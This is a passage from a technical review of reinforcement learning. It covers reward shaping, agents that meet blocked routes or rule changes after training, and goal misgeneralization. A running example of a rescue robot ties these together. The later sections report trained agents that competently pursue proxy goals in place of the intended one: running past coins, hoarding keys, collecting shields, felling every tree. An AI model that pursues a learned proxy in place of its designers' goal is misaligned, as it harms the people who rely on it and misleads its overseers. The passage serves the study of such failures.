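Backing up one metre gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−11) + 10 = −0.89, while pushing without moving gives 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.10. After five steps, the detour's discounted return is 4.75 lower than that of pushing. Over the whole episode it is 0.61 higher, the same difference as without shaping, but a robot has to complete the detour to find that out.

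A better potential would remove the difficulty. If Φ were minus the length of the shortest clear path, which is about 50 metres when the agent is at the rubble, the agent would earn 1.49 for the first step back and only 0.50 for a push. But the designer would have to know where the rubble is to calculate that potential.

In this example, the robot receives rewards at the rubble. A robot trained only in clear corridors never received such rewards, so shaping gave it no reason to prefer a detour to pushing. The proof shows which policies are best in training, but not which of several equally good policies a network will learn or how an imperfectly trained network will extrapolate.

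*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, by Wiewiora, shows that for several algorithms that estimate the values of actions, a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that has no shaping but starts with the potential added to its estimates. Shaping therefore works like an initial guess, which experience corrects in the places the agent visits.

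Initial value estimates based on distance mislead a robot at the rubble. Suppose the robot is 10 steps from the victim, starts by valuing every action at minus its current distance, and fully replaces the old estimate after each trial. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no reward for either action, a push that leaves the robot in place gets a value of 0.99 × (−10) = −9.9, while a step back gets 0.99 × (−11) = −10.89. The robot now prefers to push, and each further push raises that estimate slightly. It can eventually correct the mistake if it keeps learning and tries enough other actions, but not if its policy is fixed.

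### Earlier comparisons on robots

In 2024, two studies reported better results with rewards that they called sparse, but neither isolates sparsity.

In *Trajectory Planning of Robotic Manipulator in Dynamic Environment Exploiting DRL*, Ahmad, Hussain and Naeem (2024) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a block and carry it to a target. At each step, the sparse reward subtracted 1 if the gripper was too far from the target and another 1 if it was too close to an obstacle. The dense reward was a weighted sum of the gripper's distances from the target and the obstacle. Without an obstacle, the arm trained on the sparse reward succeeded in 94% of 100,000 random test cases, and the arm trained on the dense reward succeeded in 36%.

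With a randomly moving obstacle, success fell to 72% for the sparse version and 16% for the dense version. The sparse version hit the obstacle in 19% of cases and the dense version in only 0.3%. But the dense version failed to reach the target in 83% of cases, and it probably hit the obstacle less often partly because the arm rarely got far enough to do so.

The obstacle was present in training, so these figures do not show how agents trained with either reward would handle a new one. The dense reward was also a weak baseline. The researchers stopped training with it before it converged, and its formula, as printed, penalises distance from the obstacle unless the weight on that term is negative.

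Sivashangaran, Khairnar and Eskandarian (2024), in *Mobile Robot Exploration Without Maps via Out-of-Distribution Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a robot on new kinds of obstacles. They trained a small wheeled vehicle on a simulated racetrack and then had it explore places it had never seen. Their shaped rewards penalised collisions and closeness to the track's edge and encouraged throttle. The vehicle trained with these rewards kept too far from the walls, which slowed its laps, and overfitted, which limited its exploration.

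The simpler reward, which worked better in simulation, was the square of the throttle, with the episode ending if the vehicle touched the edge. Sivashangaran and colleagues call this reward sparse, but it is not sparse in the usual sense because the agent is rewarded for speed at every step. They were therefore comparing a complicated dense reward with a simple dense one.

The simple reward also had a flaw, because the policy trained on it drove the real vehicle in zigzags. In simulation, the policy had learned to exploit imperfections in the physics by steering rapidly from side to side, but the real sensors and motors couldn't respond fast enough. The researchers added a penalty of 2 for switching between full left and full right in consecutive steps, and the policy then transferred to the real vehicle without further training.

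Sivashangaran and colleagues also tested the racetrack policy in a simulated 50-by-50-metre area with trees and boulders, which it had never met. It covered 88% of the area. Two policies that had trained in that area on a shaped reward, with three times as much experience, covered 52% and 8%. The policies differed in training environment as well as reward, and the researchers attribute much of the difference in coverage to the racetrack, whose walls gave the policy more varied readings than scattered trees did. The vehicle also had no destination, so the test could not show whether a policy had learned the wrong goal.

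### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Robot Navigation Generalization through Scenario Augmentation*, came closer to changing only the sparsity. Both of their reward functions gave a positive reward for reaching the goal and penalised a crash. The dense one added a term for each step's progress towards the goal. This term leaves out the discount factor, so it amounts to potential-based shaping plus a small penalty for the remaining distance. That penalty can change which route is best, favouring routes that get close to the goal early.

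The researchers trained the robot five times with each reward in one simulated room of eight by eight metres, then tested it on eight tasks, including some in three new layouts. Performance in the training room was similar across rewards. In tasks five to eight, the agents trained with the dense reward had lower final scores and varied more between runs.

Trials on a physical robot gave less clear results. In a crowded room, both versions reached all three targets in about 31 seconds, and the sparse version had one collision. In a corridor and an open room, the sparse version reached three of five targets and the dense version reached four, but a difference of one target is weak evidence that the dense version is better.

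Wang and colleagues conclude that the main problem was the lack of variety in training, not the reward. Another of their agents trained in the same room, but with distances rescaled by a random factor in some episodes to make the room seem larger. It reached all five targets. All of these tests used new layouts, and none compared the two rewards by adding a single unfamiliar obstacle to a known route.

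*Driving Beyond Privilege* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) compared dense and sparse rewards for a simulated car. The dense reward for following a lane combined terms for position, heading, speed, progress and collisions. The sparse reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The agents learned a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next, and practised on its predictions. One agent trained on the sparse reward while its world model learned to match the dense-reward agent's. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs.

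| Training | Lane following, training routes | Lane following, new routes | Overtaking, training routes | Overtaking, new routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense reward | 69.5% | 40.3% | 95.3% | 0.2% |
| Sparse reward | 0% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Sparse reward with hindsight replay | 66.3% | 45.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Sparse reward, matched world model | 92.5% | 49.5% | 93.2% | 6.2% |

The agent trained on the sparse reward alone failed on the training routes, so its failure on new routes was expected. The dense-reward agent mastered overtaking on the training routes but almost never managed it on new ones, so frequent feedback did not make the skill carry over.

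Khanzada and Kwon argue that agents overfit to shaping terms, and they cite Vasan and colleagues (2024), who found that shaping sped up learning but sparse rewards often led to higher final success. But the sparse-reward agent with the matched world model also did poorly on new routes, where its success rate in overtaking fell from 93.2% to 6.2%. That was still 27 times the dense-reward agent's rate. The obstacle, a slower car that swayed a little as the agent approached, was the same in training and testing.

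*From Sparse to Dense* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used potential-based shaping with distance to the goal, so in principle its sparse and dense rewards have the same optimal policies. The choice of reward still greatly affected which policies the agents learned. On a task in which a robot arm reaches for a target, agents scored 0 with the sparse reward, 64 with the dense reward, and 94 when switched from sparse to dense early in training.

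They also tested navigation in a cross-shaped maze, where one of three goals was new at evaluation. For one goal, agents scored 69 with the dense reward and 58 with the sparse reward. For the other two, the scores differed by less than three points. Switching from the sparse to the dense reward worked better than using either alone. Another test used a maze with unfamiliar wall textures, but neither test blocked a route.

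Some recent evidence favours dense rewards more clearly. *SA-VLA* (2026) compared sparse and dense rewards in the further training of robot-arm models that act on images and written instructions. When the tasks were spatially perturbed, the models learned faster and more steadily with dense rewards, even in tests without adaptation to the specific task. The proposed explanation is that frequent feedback stops a model from overfitting to chance events during exploration. Spatial perturbations are quite different from a blocked route, but the result is evidence against a general rule that sparse rewards generalise better.

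*Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) reports gains of up to ten percentage points over earlier methods on two types of task that were missing from pretraining. However, the robot's policy kept training on those tasks with a learned dense reward, which would not be possible for a rescue robot with a fixed policy.

No published experiment appears to have varied only the sparsity of the reward and then tested the agents on a new kind of obstacle. For the rescue robot, one could train two groups of agents in buildings without rubble, adding a potential-based distance term to the reward for only one group, until both groups find the victim equally often. Blocking the corridor would then show whether shaping affects the agents' ability to find a detour. Moving the victim to a side room in some of the blocked buildings would show whether shaping affects the goal they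 pursue.

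## Experiments that block or change the route after training

Researchers have run versions of the blocked-corridor test since about 1990, though without comparing sparse and shaped rewards. They train an agent to reach a goal, then block its route or change the rules along it without moving the goal. The test can measure how well the trained policy handles the change on first contact, or how quickly the agent recovers if it can keep learning. Most of the detailed figures are for recovery, although only first-contact performance matters for a rescue robot with a fixed policy and a single attempt.

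### Sutton's blocked path and new shortcut

The earliest of these experiments tested *Dyna*, a design in which the agent learns a model of its world and practises on that model between real moves. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton placed Dyna agents in small grid mazes with a sparse reward of +1 for entering the goal and 0 for every other move. Reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start.

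Practicing on a model helps when the reward is this sparse. An agent that learned only from real moves added about one step to its policy per trip, so after the first trip it knew only the last step before the goal. An agent that made 100 simulated moves on the model for every real one had usually found the best path by its fourth trip.

In the blocking experiment, the agents had 1,000 steps to learn a short path. Sutton then closed that path, opened a longer one and ran the agents for another 2,000 steps. He compared three agents, each with ten imagined moves per real move, and averaged the results over 50 runs. Two were versions of *Dyna-Q*, which keeps an estimate Q of future reward for every action in every position. Both reliably found the longer path after about 800 steps. The third, *Dyna-AHC*, stores its policy separately from its estimates of how good each position is, and it earned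 almost nothing after the change.

A world model therefore did not prevent a long delay. One bump is enough for the agent to record in its model that the path is closed, but the value estimates that guide its actions change more slowly. Suppose the rescue robot stands at the rubble, ten steps from the victim by the old route, and values driving forward at 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. It also knows that a 50-step detour is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. Driving forward now earns nothing and leaves the robot in place, so the action's new value is 0.99 times the value of the best action there, which is still driving forward. Even if each update fully replaces the old estimate, the value falls by only 1% at a time and takes 40 updates to reach the detour's value.

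Without a model, the robot has to push at the rubble for each of those updates. A Dyna agent can make some of them using experience simulated by its learned model. The robot must also correct its estimates for the positions it passed on the way, and it may have no good estimate of the detour at first.

Sutton's agents were reset only when they reached the goal, so their search for the longer path was one uninterrupted attempt until the first new reward. This makes the experiment more relevant than many later ones to a robot that has only one attempt, provided that the robot is allowed to learn during that attempt. But 800 steps at ten seconds each would take over two hours, and the return for finding the victim that late would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 0.0003. The agents could also bump into barriers without harm, which is not true of a robot in unstable rubble.

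Sutton's other experiment made the task easier. The agents learned a long path for 3,000 steps, after which he opened a shortcut and left the long path intact. Only one agent found the shortcut. It was the version of Dyna-Q with an *exploration bonus*, which changes the usual update to

Q ← Q + β(r + ε√n + γe(y) − Q)

Here r is the reward, e(y) is the value of the best action in the next position y, and β sets how far each update moves the estimate. The bonus is ε√n, where n is the number of steps since the agent last tried this action in this position and ε is a small constant. Actions slowly become more attractive the longer they go untried, and planning passes the bonus back to earlier positions, so the agent may cross half the maze to test a wall again.

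The agent did not need the bonus to detect the blocked path, because its usual route stopped working. A new shortcut leaves the usual route working, so the agent can easily miss it. Because it explored more, the agent with the bonus earned reward at a slightly lower rate before the shortcut opened, and Sutton expected it to do worse in the long run in a world that never changes.

Researchers still use the blocking maze. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reruns it with up to 50 imagined moves per real one and an ε of 0.0001. With that ε, an action the agent has not tried for 10,000 steps gets a bonus of 0.01.

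Sutton's agents stored their estimates in tables and could tell every position apart. A neural network generalizes between positions, which can make learned behavior harder to correct. In *A Computational Theory of Learning Flexible Reward-Seeking Behavior with Place Cells* (2022), simulated rats controlled by deep Q-networks kept trying to go through passages that a change of layout had closed, and needed a lot of trial and error to relearn the maze. The paper's own model imitates place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular location. It stores the connections between places and can recompute the way to a goal when they change. Its success rate returned to 100% after 100 rounds of re-exploration, which is fast but still too slow for a robot that has only one attempt.

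### Changing the rules without notice

*NovGrid*, the set of changeable grid worlds described earlier, lets the experimenter change a rule at a chosen episode without telling the agent. For example, a door may need two keys at once (a barrier), lava may become safe to cross (a shortcut), or a door may open with a blue key instead of a yellow one (a delta).

Balloch and colleagues define separate measures for an agent's initial performance after a change and for its recovery. *Resilience* is the trained agent's performance after the change but before any further learning, minus the performance of an agent that acts at random. *One-shot adaptive performance* is the agent's performance after learning from a single episode. *Adaptive efficiency* is the number of steps it needs to converge again, and *asymptotic adaptive performance* is its final performance.

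A trained agent's resilience can fall even when the agent performs as well as before, because a shortcut may make the task easier for a random agent.

As a baseline, Balloch and colleagues trained a PPO agent for 500,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid with two keys and a door, then changed which key opened the door. The agent's resilience was 0.05, compared with a random agent that earned nothing. After one more episode of learning, its performance was 0.22. It took about 300,000 steps to converge, more than half the length of its original training, and ended at a reward of about 0.8, below its earlier level.

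The agent's poor performance at first contact is unsurprising, because it had no way to detect the change before the yellow key failed. The network also had no memory, and the scene looked the same after the failure, so the agent chose among its actions with the same probabilities as before. A network with memory could switch keys after one failure, but it would have been unlikely to learn this unless some keys had also failed in training.

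Rubble looks unfamiliar from a distance, so a robot might take a detour before touching it. *NovGrid* cannot test this when the changed object looks the same as before, but it does cleanly test how an agent copes when a familiar action stops working.

Resilience is the most relevant of these measures for the rescue robot, because even one-shot performance requires a complete failed episode and then another try in the same building.

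### Recovery with a learned world model

In *Dyna*, imagined experience shortened the time an agent needed to learn a route. Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, tested whether imagined experience also helps neural-network agents recover when their environment changes. They compared three agents in 8-by-8 grids with a sparse reward. The first was an ordinary PPO agent. The second, *DreamerV2*, learns a neural world model and trains its policy only on imagined experience. The third, their own *WorldCloner*, combines a neural policy with a world model made of explicit rules.

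A rule in WorldCloner has a situation, an action and an effect. For example, if the agent stands at the locked door with the yellow key and tries to unlock it, the door unlocks. The agent stops learning once it has mastered the task. If the same rule then fails twice in a row, the agent treats this as a change and resumes learning. It corrects the rule and retrains its policy on a mixture of 60% real and 40% imagined experience.

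The table shows how many real steps each agent needed after the change to reach 95% of its final performance, averaged over three runs.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Lava becomes safe | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
| Lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

The last change most resembles a blocked corridor, because the agents had been taking a short route through the lava and then had to learn a longer one through the maze. The two agents with world models recovered in about half the steps that PPO needed, which would still take about four months at ten seconds a step.

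WorldCloner can correct a rule after a single observation, so most of its recovery time must have gone to discovering what worked instead, such as the blue key, and then retraining its network. Using a larger share of imagined experience did not solve this, because the agent then no longer recovered its full performance. In some runs, DreamerV2 and WorldCloner found a new solution early but did not settle on it consistently.

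DreamerV2's failure with the safe lava resembles that of Sutton's agents without the exploration bonus. Its world model continued to predict that lava was deadly, so its policy avoided lava and no new experience corrected the model. Because the longer route still worked, nothing prompted the agent to look for a shorter one. In several runs, it still had not adapted after 2.5 million further steps. PPO and WorldCloner did find the shortcut through small variations in their behaviour, but they took more than 25,000 steps to react at all.

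None of these figures measures how an agent behaves the first time it meets a change. When the lava became deadly, an agent could walk into it, lose the episode and start another as often as it needed to. The experiment shows that a world model can reduce the number of failures before an agent recovers. That is useful to engineers who can retrain a robot in simulation after a failed mission, but it is not evidence that the robot would survive the mission.

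The way an agent explores also affects its recovery. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, compared eleven exploration methods on the changed key, which he introduced after five million training steps. *NoisyNets*, which adds adjustable noise to the network's weights, did well on adaptive efficiency and on a second measure, which added the agent's final reward before the change to the area under its reward curve afterwards. The second measure favours agents that recover quickly and fully.

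The comparison of adaptive efficiency included only runs that converged both before and after the change, so a method that usually fails to recover but is fast when it succeeds could score well. When lava became safe, some methods found the shortcut and others never did.

Balloch also tested a simulated walking robot whose thigh suddenly became longer. NoisyNets and DIAYN, a method that learns a set of distinct behaviours, recovered best. Methods that performed better before this change also tended to perform better after it, but he did not see that pattern with the changed key. The agent with the highest training score may therefore not be the one that recovers fastest.

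### A planner among unexpected obstacles

WorldCloner and DreamerV2 use their models to retrain a policy. An agent can also use its model just before each move to search for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. It can then act on new information without retraining a network.

Hlynsson (2021), in *Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning*, tested such a planner against PPO by adding obstacles after training. The agents had to turn a toy car on a turntable, or raise and lower the camera, until the view matched a goal picture. The 18 turntable angles and nine camera heights gave 162 possible viewpoints. An attempt succeeded only if the agent matched the picture in fewer than twice the minimum number of moves, and PPO received no reward for failed attempts.

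The planner used a network that predicts how each action changes a compressed version of the picture. It searched for the sequence of actions whose predicted result was most similar to the goal. It carried out the first action and then planned again from the new viewpoint.

Hlynsson trained both agents until they succeeded in 80% of attempts. He then blocked roughly a quarter of the viewpoints in a checkerboard pattern, so that any move into one of them did nothing. Neither agent had trained with these obstacles. The planner lost about 10% of its performance and PPO lost 50%. The gap is large whether these figures are percentage points, which would put the planner at about 70% and PPO at 30%, or shares of the original 80%, which would put them at about 72% and 40%.

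It is less clear that planning caused the gap. The pictures did not show the obstacles, and the planner's network had learned that every move works, so its predictions were wrong wherever a viewpoint was blocked. But the planner had a rule against repeating an action at the same viewpoint, so after a failed move it had to try something else. PPO had no such rule, and it received the same two pictures after a failed move as before it. If it always took its most probable action, it would have repeated the failed move until time ran out.

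A fair test of planning would give PPO the same rule. If that closed most of the gap, it would suggest that a short memory of failed actions can help the rescue robot even without a world model.

The obstacles were also easy to get past. Every blocked viewpoint had free neighbours, so going round one took at most two extra moves. The rescue robot's detour adds 40 steps and begins by leading away from the victim. A planner would have to look much further ahead to find it, and Hlynsson warns that the amount of computation can grow explosively, since the network has to evaluate every state the search considers.

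The ranking changed once the agents could train with the obstacles in place. PPO quickly returned to top performance. A deep Q-network that Hlynsson also tested did not recover in the time he allowed, and the planner could not retrain in the changed environment. PPO had still done far worse than the planner when it first met the obstacles, so measuring only its final performance would have missed the problem.

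### Plans that lead to unreachable places

Many planners use a neural network to generate intermediate targets, such as a doorway on the way to a distant room. The network may generate a target that the agent cannot reach, a failure that a simple policy cannot have. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) calls such targets *hallucinated* and the resulting behaviour *delusional*.

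They distinguish between targets that are impossible from any starting point and targets that are impossible only from where the agent is now. For the rescue robot, a position inside a solid wall is impossible from anywhere. A room on the floor above may be reachable until the robot drops through a hole and has no way back up.

To study both kinds, the researchers built a small game in which the agent crosses a grid full of lava, collects a sword and a shield, and then fights a monster. The only reward comes from defeating the monster, and approaching it without both items ends the episode. The agent cannot drop items, so once it has the sword, it can no longer reach any state without it. About 3% of the targets proposed by one planner, *Skipper*, were impossible states, and another 5% were real states that the agent could no longer reach.

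*LEAP*, another planner in the study, plans a sequence of targets, and one unreachable target can invalidate the whole sequence. Even a small error rate can therefore spoil many plans. If each of five targets had an independent 8% chance of being unreachable, 34% of plans would contain at least one unreachable target.

Zhao and colleagues mention goal misgeneralization as a related case, since an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal also has a problematic target. But either failure can occur without the other. A robot whose final goal is to find the victim can fail because it targets a doorway it can't reach, and a robot that seeks corridor ends can plan a feasible route to an empty one.

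Their remedy is a second network, an *evaluator*, that estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach a proposed target g from its current state s. After each move to a new state s′, the estimate D changes according to

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ satisfies the target and infinite if the episode has ended without the agent reaching it. The evaluator learns a probability for each possible number of steps rather than a single number. Adding the probabilities for 1 to τ steps gives the chance of reaching the target within τ steps, and the planner can reject targets whose chance is too low.

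If rubble blocked the corridor and the route with the detour took 60 steps, a correct evaluator would accept the corridor's end as a target when the robot had 60 steps to reach it, but reject it when the robot had only 20. If the robot kept learning while it pushed at the rubble, each push would leave it in the same place and add one step to its estimate of the distance to the target. Assuming that each update fully replaced the old estimate, six pushes would raise an estimate of ten steps to 16, the top of the range in the experiments.

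Hindsight replay trains the evaluator on places the agent did reach, so it supplies few examples of unreachable ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore drew half of the evaluator's training targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from the network that proposes targets. The last group matters most for impossible states, which the agent never experiences.

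In the main test, agents trained on 50 layouts of the game for 1.5 million steps and then faced new layouts, some with less lava and some with more. The researchers repeated the training 20 times. With the evaluator, Skipper chose unreachable targets less often and succeeded more often in the new layouts. LEAP improved in the same two ways in a separate environment designed to produce impossible targets.

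The evaluator also significantly improved the performance of a version of Dyna on the training layouts. It rejected imagined moves whose predicted result the agent could not reach in one step, which kept those errors out of the agent's value estimates. This test concerned learning in a familiar environment, so it is not evidence about how agents behave when they first meet a new obstacle.

The evaluator can also reject a target that the agent could have reached, and the planner may then choose a riskier one. The rescue robot, for example, might dismiss the detour and head for the damaged wall. Even when the evaluator correctly rejects a target, the robot still needs a better one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the planner can generate new targets or explore more at random, but random exploration may be slow or dangerous in a collapsed building.

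*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) presents the evaluator with two other planning aids. An attention mechanism restricts the planner to the parts of a scene that matter for its current intention, and Skipper divides a long task into shorter ones. The thesis studies how agents perform in new environments without further learning, and it reports significant improvements outside the training tasks.

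The new layouts in the sword-and-shield game rearranged lava, an obstacle the agents had met throughout training. An evaluator trained in buildings without rubble would have to extrapolate to a blocked corridor, just as a policy would, and might still estimate that the corridor's end was 20 steps away. An attention mechanism could make this worse if it had learned to ignore objects on the floor because none had affected the route during training.

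## Experiments in which the agent passes the obstacles but pursues the wrong goal

In the blocked-route experiments, the goal stayed where it had been during training, so the results could not show whether an agent was seeking something else in the same place. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues ran four experiments with arcade-style games in which they separated the goal from whatever had accompanied it in training.

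All four experiments used the same kind of agent. It saw the screen as pixels, had no memory of earlier frames and trained with PPO, normally for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels. With so many layouts, it could not succeed by memorising routes and had to learn to navigate. It did not keep learning during the tests.

### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to run and jump past obstacles and enemies to reach the coin, which ends the episode. The coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end during training, but was in a random place in the test. The agent dodged the enemies as competently as it had in training, but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

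An agent that runs through a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would collect a coin it could not see. Their agent collected visible coins more often than that, so the coin may have had some influence on it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Over ten training runs, their agents earned nearly the same average reward whether the coin was visible or not, which suggests that they collected it mostly by accident.

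An agent that runs to the end of the level could be pursuing more than one proxy goal. It might have learned to go to the wall that had always been next to the coin, or simply to keep moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. An agent that sought the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

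The agent's value estimates suggested a different goal. Alongside the policy, PPO trains a *critic*, which estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation. Training uses these estimates to judge the policy's actions, but the trained agent does not use them to choose moves. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall. In a separate check on 950 images, the estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

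The policy and the critic shared most of a network and had trained on the same reward in the same levels, but the policy had learned to move right, while the critic assigned high value to the wall. Engineers who used the critic to predict where the agent would stop would have been wrong every time.

### Mazes, keys and chests

In the first maze experiment, the agent was a mouse looking for cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. During the test, it was in a random place, but the mouse still went to the corner. As in CoinRun, the agent had learned to go in a direction or to a place instead of to the object that earned the reward.

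The second maze experiment separated the goal's color from its shape. The agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. Occasionally it got stuck in a corner. Whether choosing the gem was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted, because the training reward fitted "reach the line" and "reach the yellow thing" equally well.

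In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to examine whether the original agent had preferred colour to shape. They noticed that the original program shrank each image from 512 to 64 pixels across before the agent saw it, which made the line vanish about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. They redrew both objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends. Most of their first 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the vanishing line did not fully explain this preference.

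They then replaced the red line with a green one. Many of the agents now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. The agents' training differed only in the random seed, which determined the network's starting weights and the levels it trained on.

The proposed explanation is that the image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either. An agent that relies on the red grid will detect a yellow gem more readily than a green line, while one that relies on the green grid can detect both. With a black background, the agents' choices between a red line and a green line explained 56% of the variation in their choices between the gem and the red line. Much of the apparent preference for colour therefore came from which grid an agent used,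 and the choice of grid did not affect its reward in training.

Some preferences were very rare. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. A designer who trained five agents would have about a 1% chance of getting one like it.

In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys in a maze and uses up one key for each chest it opens. Only opening chests earns a reward, so collecting keys, the proxy goal, is a means to the intended goal. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. The test mazes reversed this ratio, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest.

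Collecting the extra keys may reduce the agent's reward only slightly. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so opening a chest 30 steps late reduces the value of the reward by about 3%. But the screen displayed the agent's inventory in the top right corner, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown there. It then received no reward for any chest it had left unopened.

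### A test for goal-directed behaviour

A person watching the CoinRun agent can see that it is competent. Langosco and colleagues also wanted a formal way to tell an agent with a wrong goal from one that has stopped acting sensibly. Their test asks which of two explanations better predicts the path τ that the agent took. One is that it was pursuing some goal R. The other is that it was a *device*, a rule that responds to its surroundings without optimizing anything. The probabilities of the path under the two explanations are

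p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

The first sum runs over all possible goals R and the second over all possible devices d. η is the weight of each goal or device before the path is observed. By this definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the test and p_agent is larger than p_device on average.

Langosco and colleagues calculated these probabilities for a grid of 20 by 20 squares, in which every accessible square was a possible goal with equal weight. They assumed that an agent heads for its goal but makes some random moves, and averaged over every possible proportion of random moves. A device's moves depended only on the type of square it was facing (empty, wall, start or goal), again with some randomness.

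A goal can explain a long, direct path much more compactly than a list of moves can. Suppose the agent can reach all 400 squares and takes the only shortest route to one of them, which is 20 steps long. Guessing the goal at random gives a 1 in 400 chance of predicting the whole route, while guessing each of the 20 moves separately gives a chance of 1 in 4²⁰, or about one in a trillion. Treating the agent as a device that follows a rule such as "go straight until you face a wall" can predict the route better than guessing each move, but it can't explain a well-chosen turn in open space.

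The table gives the results for four kinds of path. A lower number in the middle columns means a better explanation.

| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
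| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

If the logarithms are natural, the path to the old position was about eight million times as probable under the goal explanation as under the device explanation, and the random path was about 14 times as probable under the device explanation. The agent that went to the wrong place received the same score as the one that always found the goal, so the reward is also needed to tell them apart.

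The researchers generated these paths to match the four cases rather than taking them from a trained network. For goal misgeneralization they used the shortest path to the old position, and for capability failure up to 50 random moves, switching to a memorised route if the path crossed it. The table therefore shows that the test can sort clear examples of its own categories, but not that it would work on the CoinRun agent. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful prior weights for goals are hard to define, that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in large environments, and that the division into agents and devices is restrictive.

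A robot stuck at rubble would be harder for the test to classify than one moving randomly. Its route is also the shortest path to the square in front of the rubble, and that square is one of the possible goals. If the route included several turns, the test might classify the robot as goal-directed, although an engineer would say it was stuck.

### Monsters, shields and trees

In their sphere experiment, Shah and colleagues changed how the agent's partner behaved, and the agent followed it even when it was misleading. In their Monster Gridworld, the agent removes the obstacles itself.

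The grid has 14 by 14 squares and starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase the agent. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point if it meets a monster without a shield. If it has a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear. Shields earn no points. Monsters sometimes move twice in a turn, so the agent cannot simply outrun them. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

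One group of agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields, which reduced the number of apples they ate. They still ate some apples, so their behaviour fell between pursuing the intended goal and a fixed preference for shields. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both collected shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

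The agents trained on short episodes had received points for apples and never for shields, so they had the information to tell the two goals apart. But a policy that always put shields first also scored well within 25 steps, so training did little to correct it. The designers would not have noticed the problem in tests of the same length, because the difference appeared only after the agent had succeeded against the monsters.

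In Tree Gridworld, the agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops down, but its success creates a shortage because new trees are less likely to appear when fewer are left. The chance of a new tree at each step is about 29% with nine trees standing, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The best policy therefore leaves most of the trees standing.

The agent learned in a single run without resets. At first it was so bad at chopping trees that any improvement earned more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment and earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained. In a version where no new trees could grow once all were gone, it never recovered.

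Shah and colleagues treat this as goal misgeneralization, because the agent's early experience was consistent with two goals, "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". A simpler explanation could also be that the agent had not yet learned what happens when the trees run out. Under both explanations, the agent's own actions led to a situation it had not experienced before. A rescue robot could do the same by pushing debris from one corridor into the only other exit.

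### Predicting an agent's goals from its training

These experiments show that an agent can acquire an unintended goal, but not which one to expect. Brown and Young trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and tried to predict from that training which goal each agent would acquire. They trained 12 agents on one object and 96 on two in succession, and tested each of the 108 agents 100 times on every pair of the 24 test objects.

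The scores that predicted about 90% of an agent's remaining choices were Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. If objects A and B have scores V(A) and V(B), the predicted probability that the agent chooses A over B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V(A) − V(B)) / 400))

The scores work only if the agent's preferences are consistent, because no set of scores can fit an agent that usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The exact success rate, 89.73%, comes from fitting the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and excludes pairs that were nearly tied.

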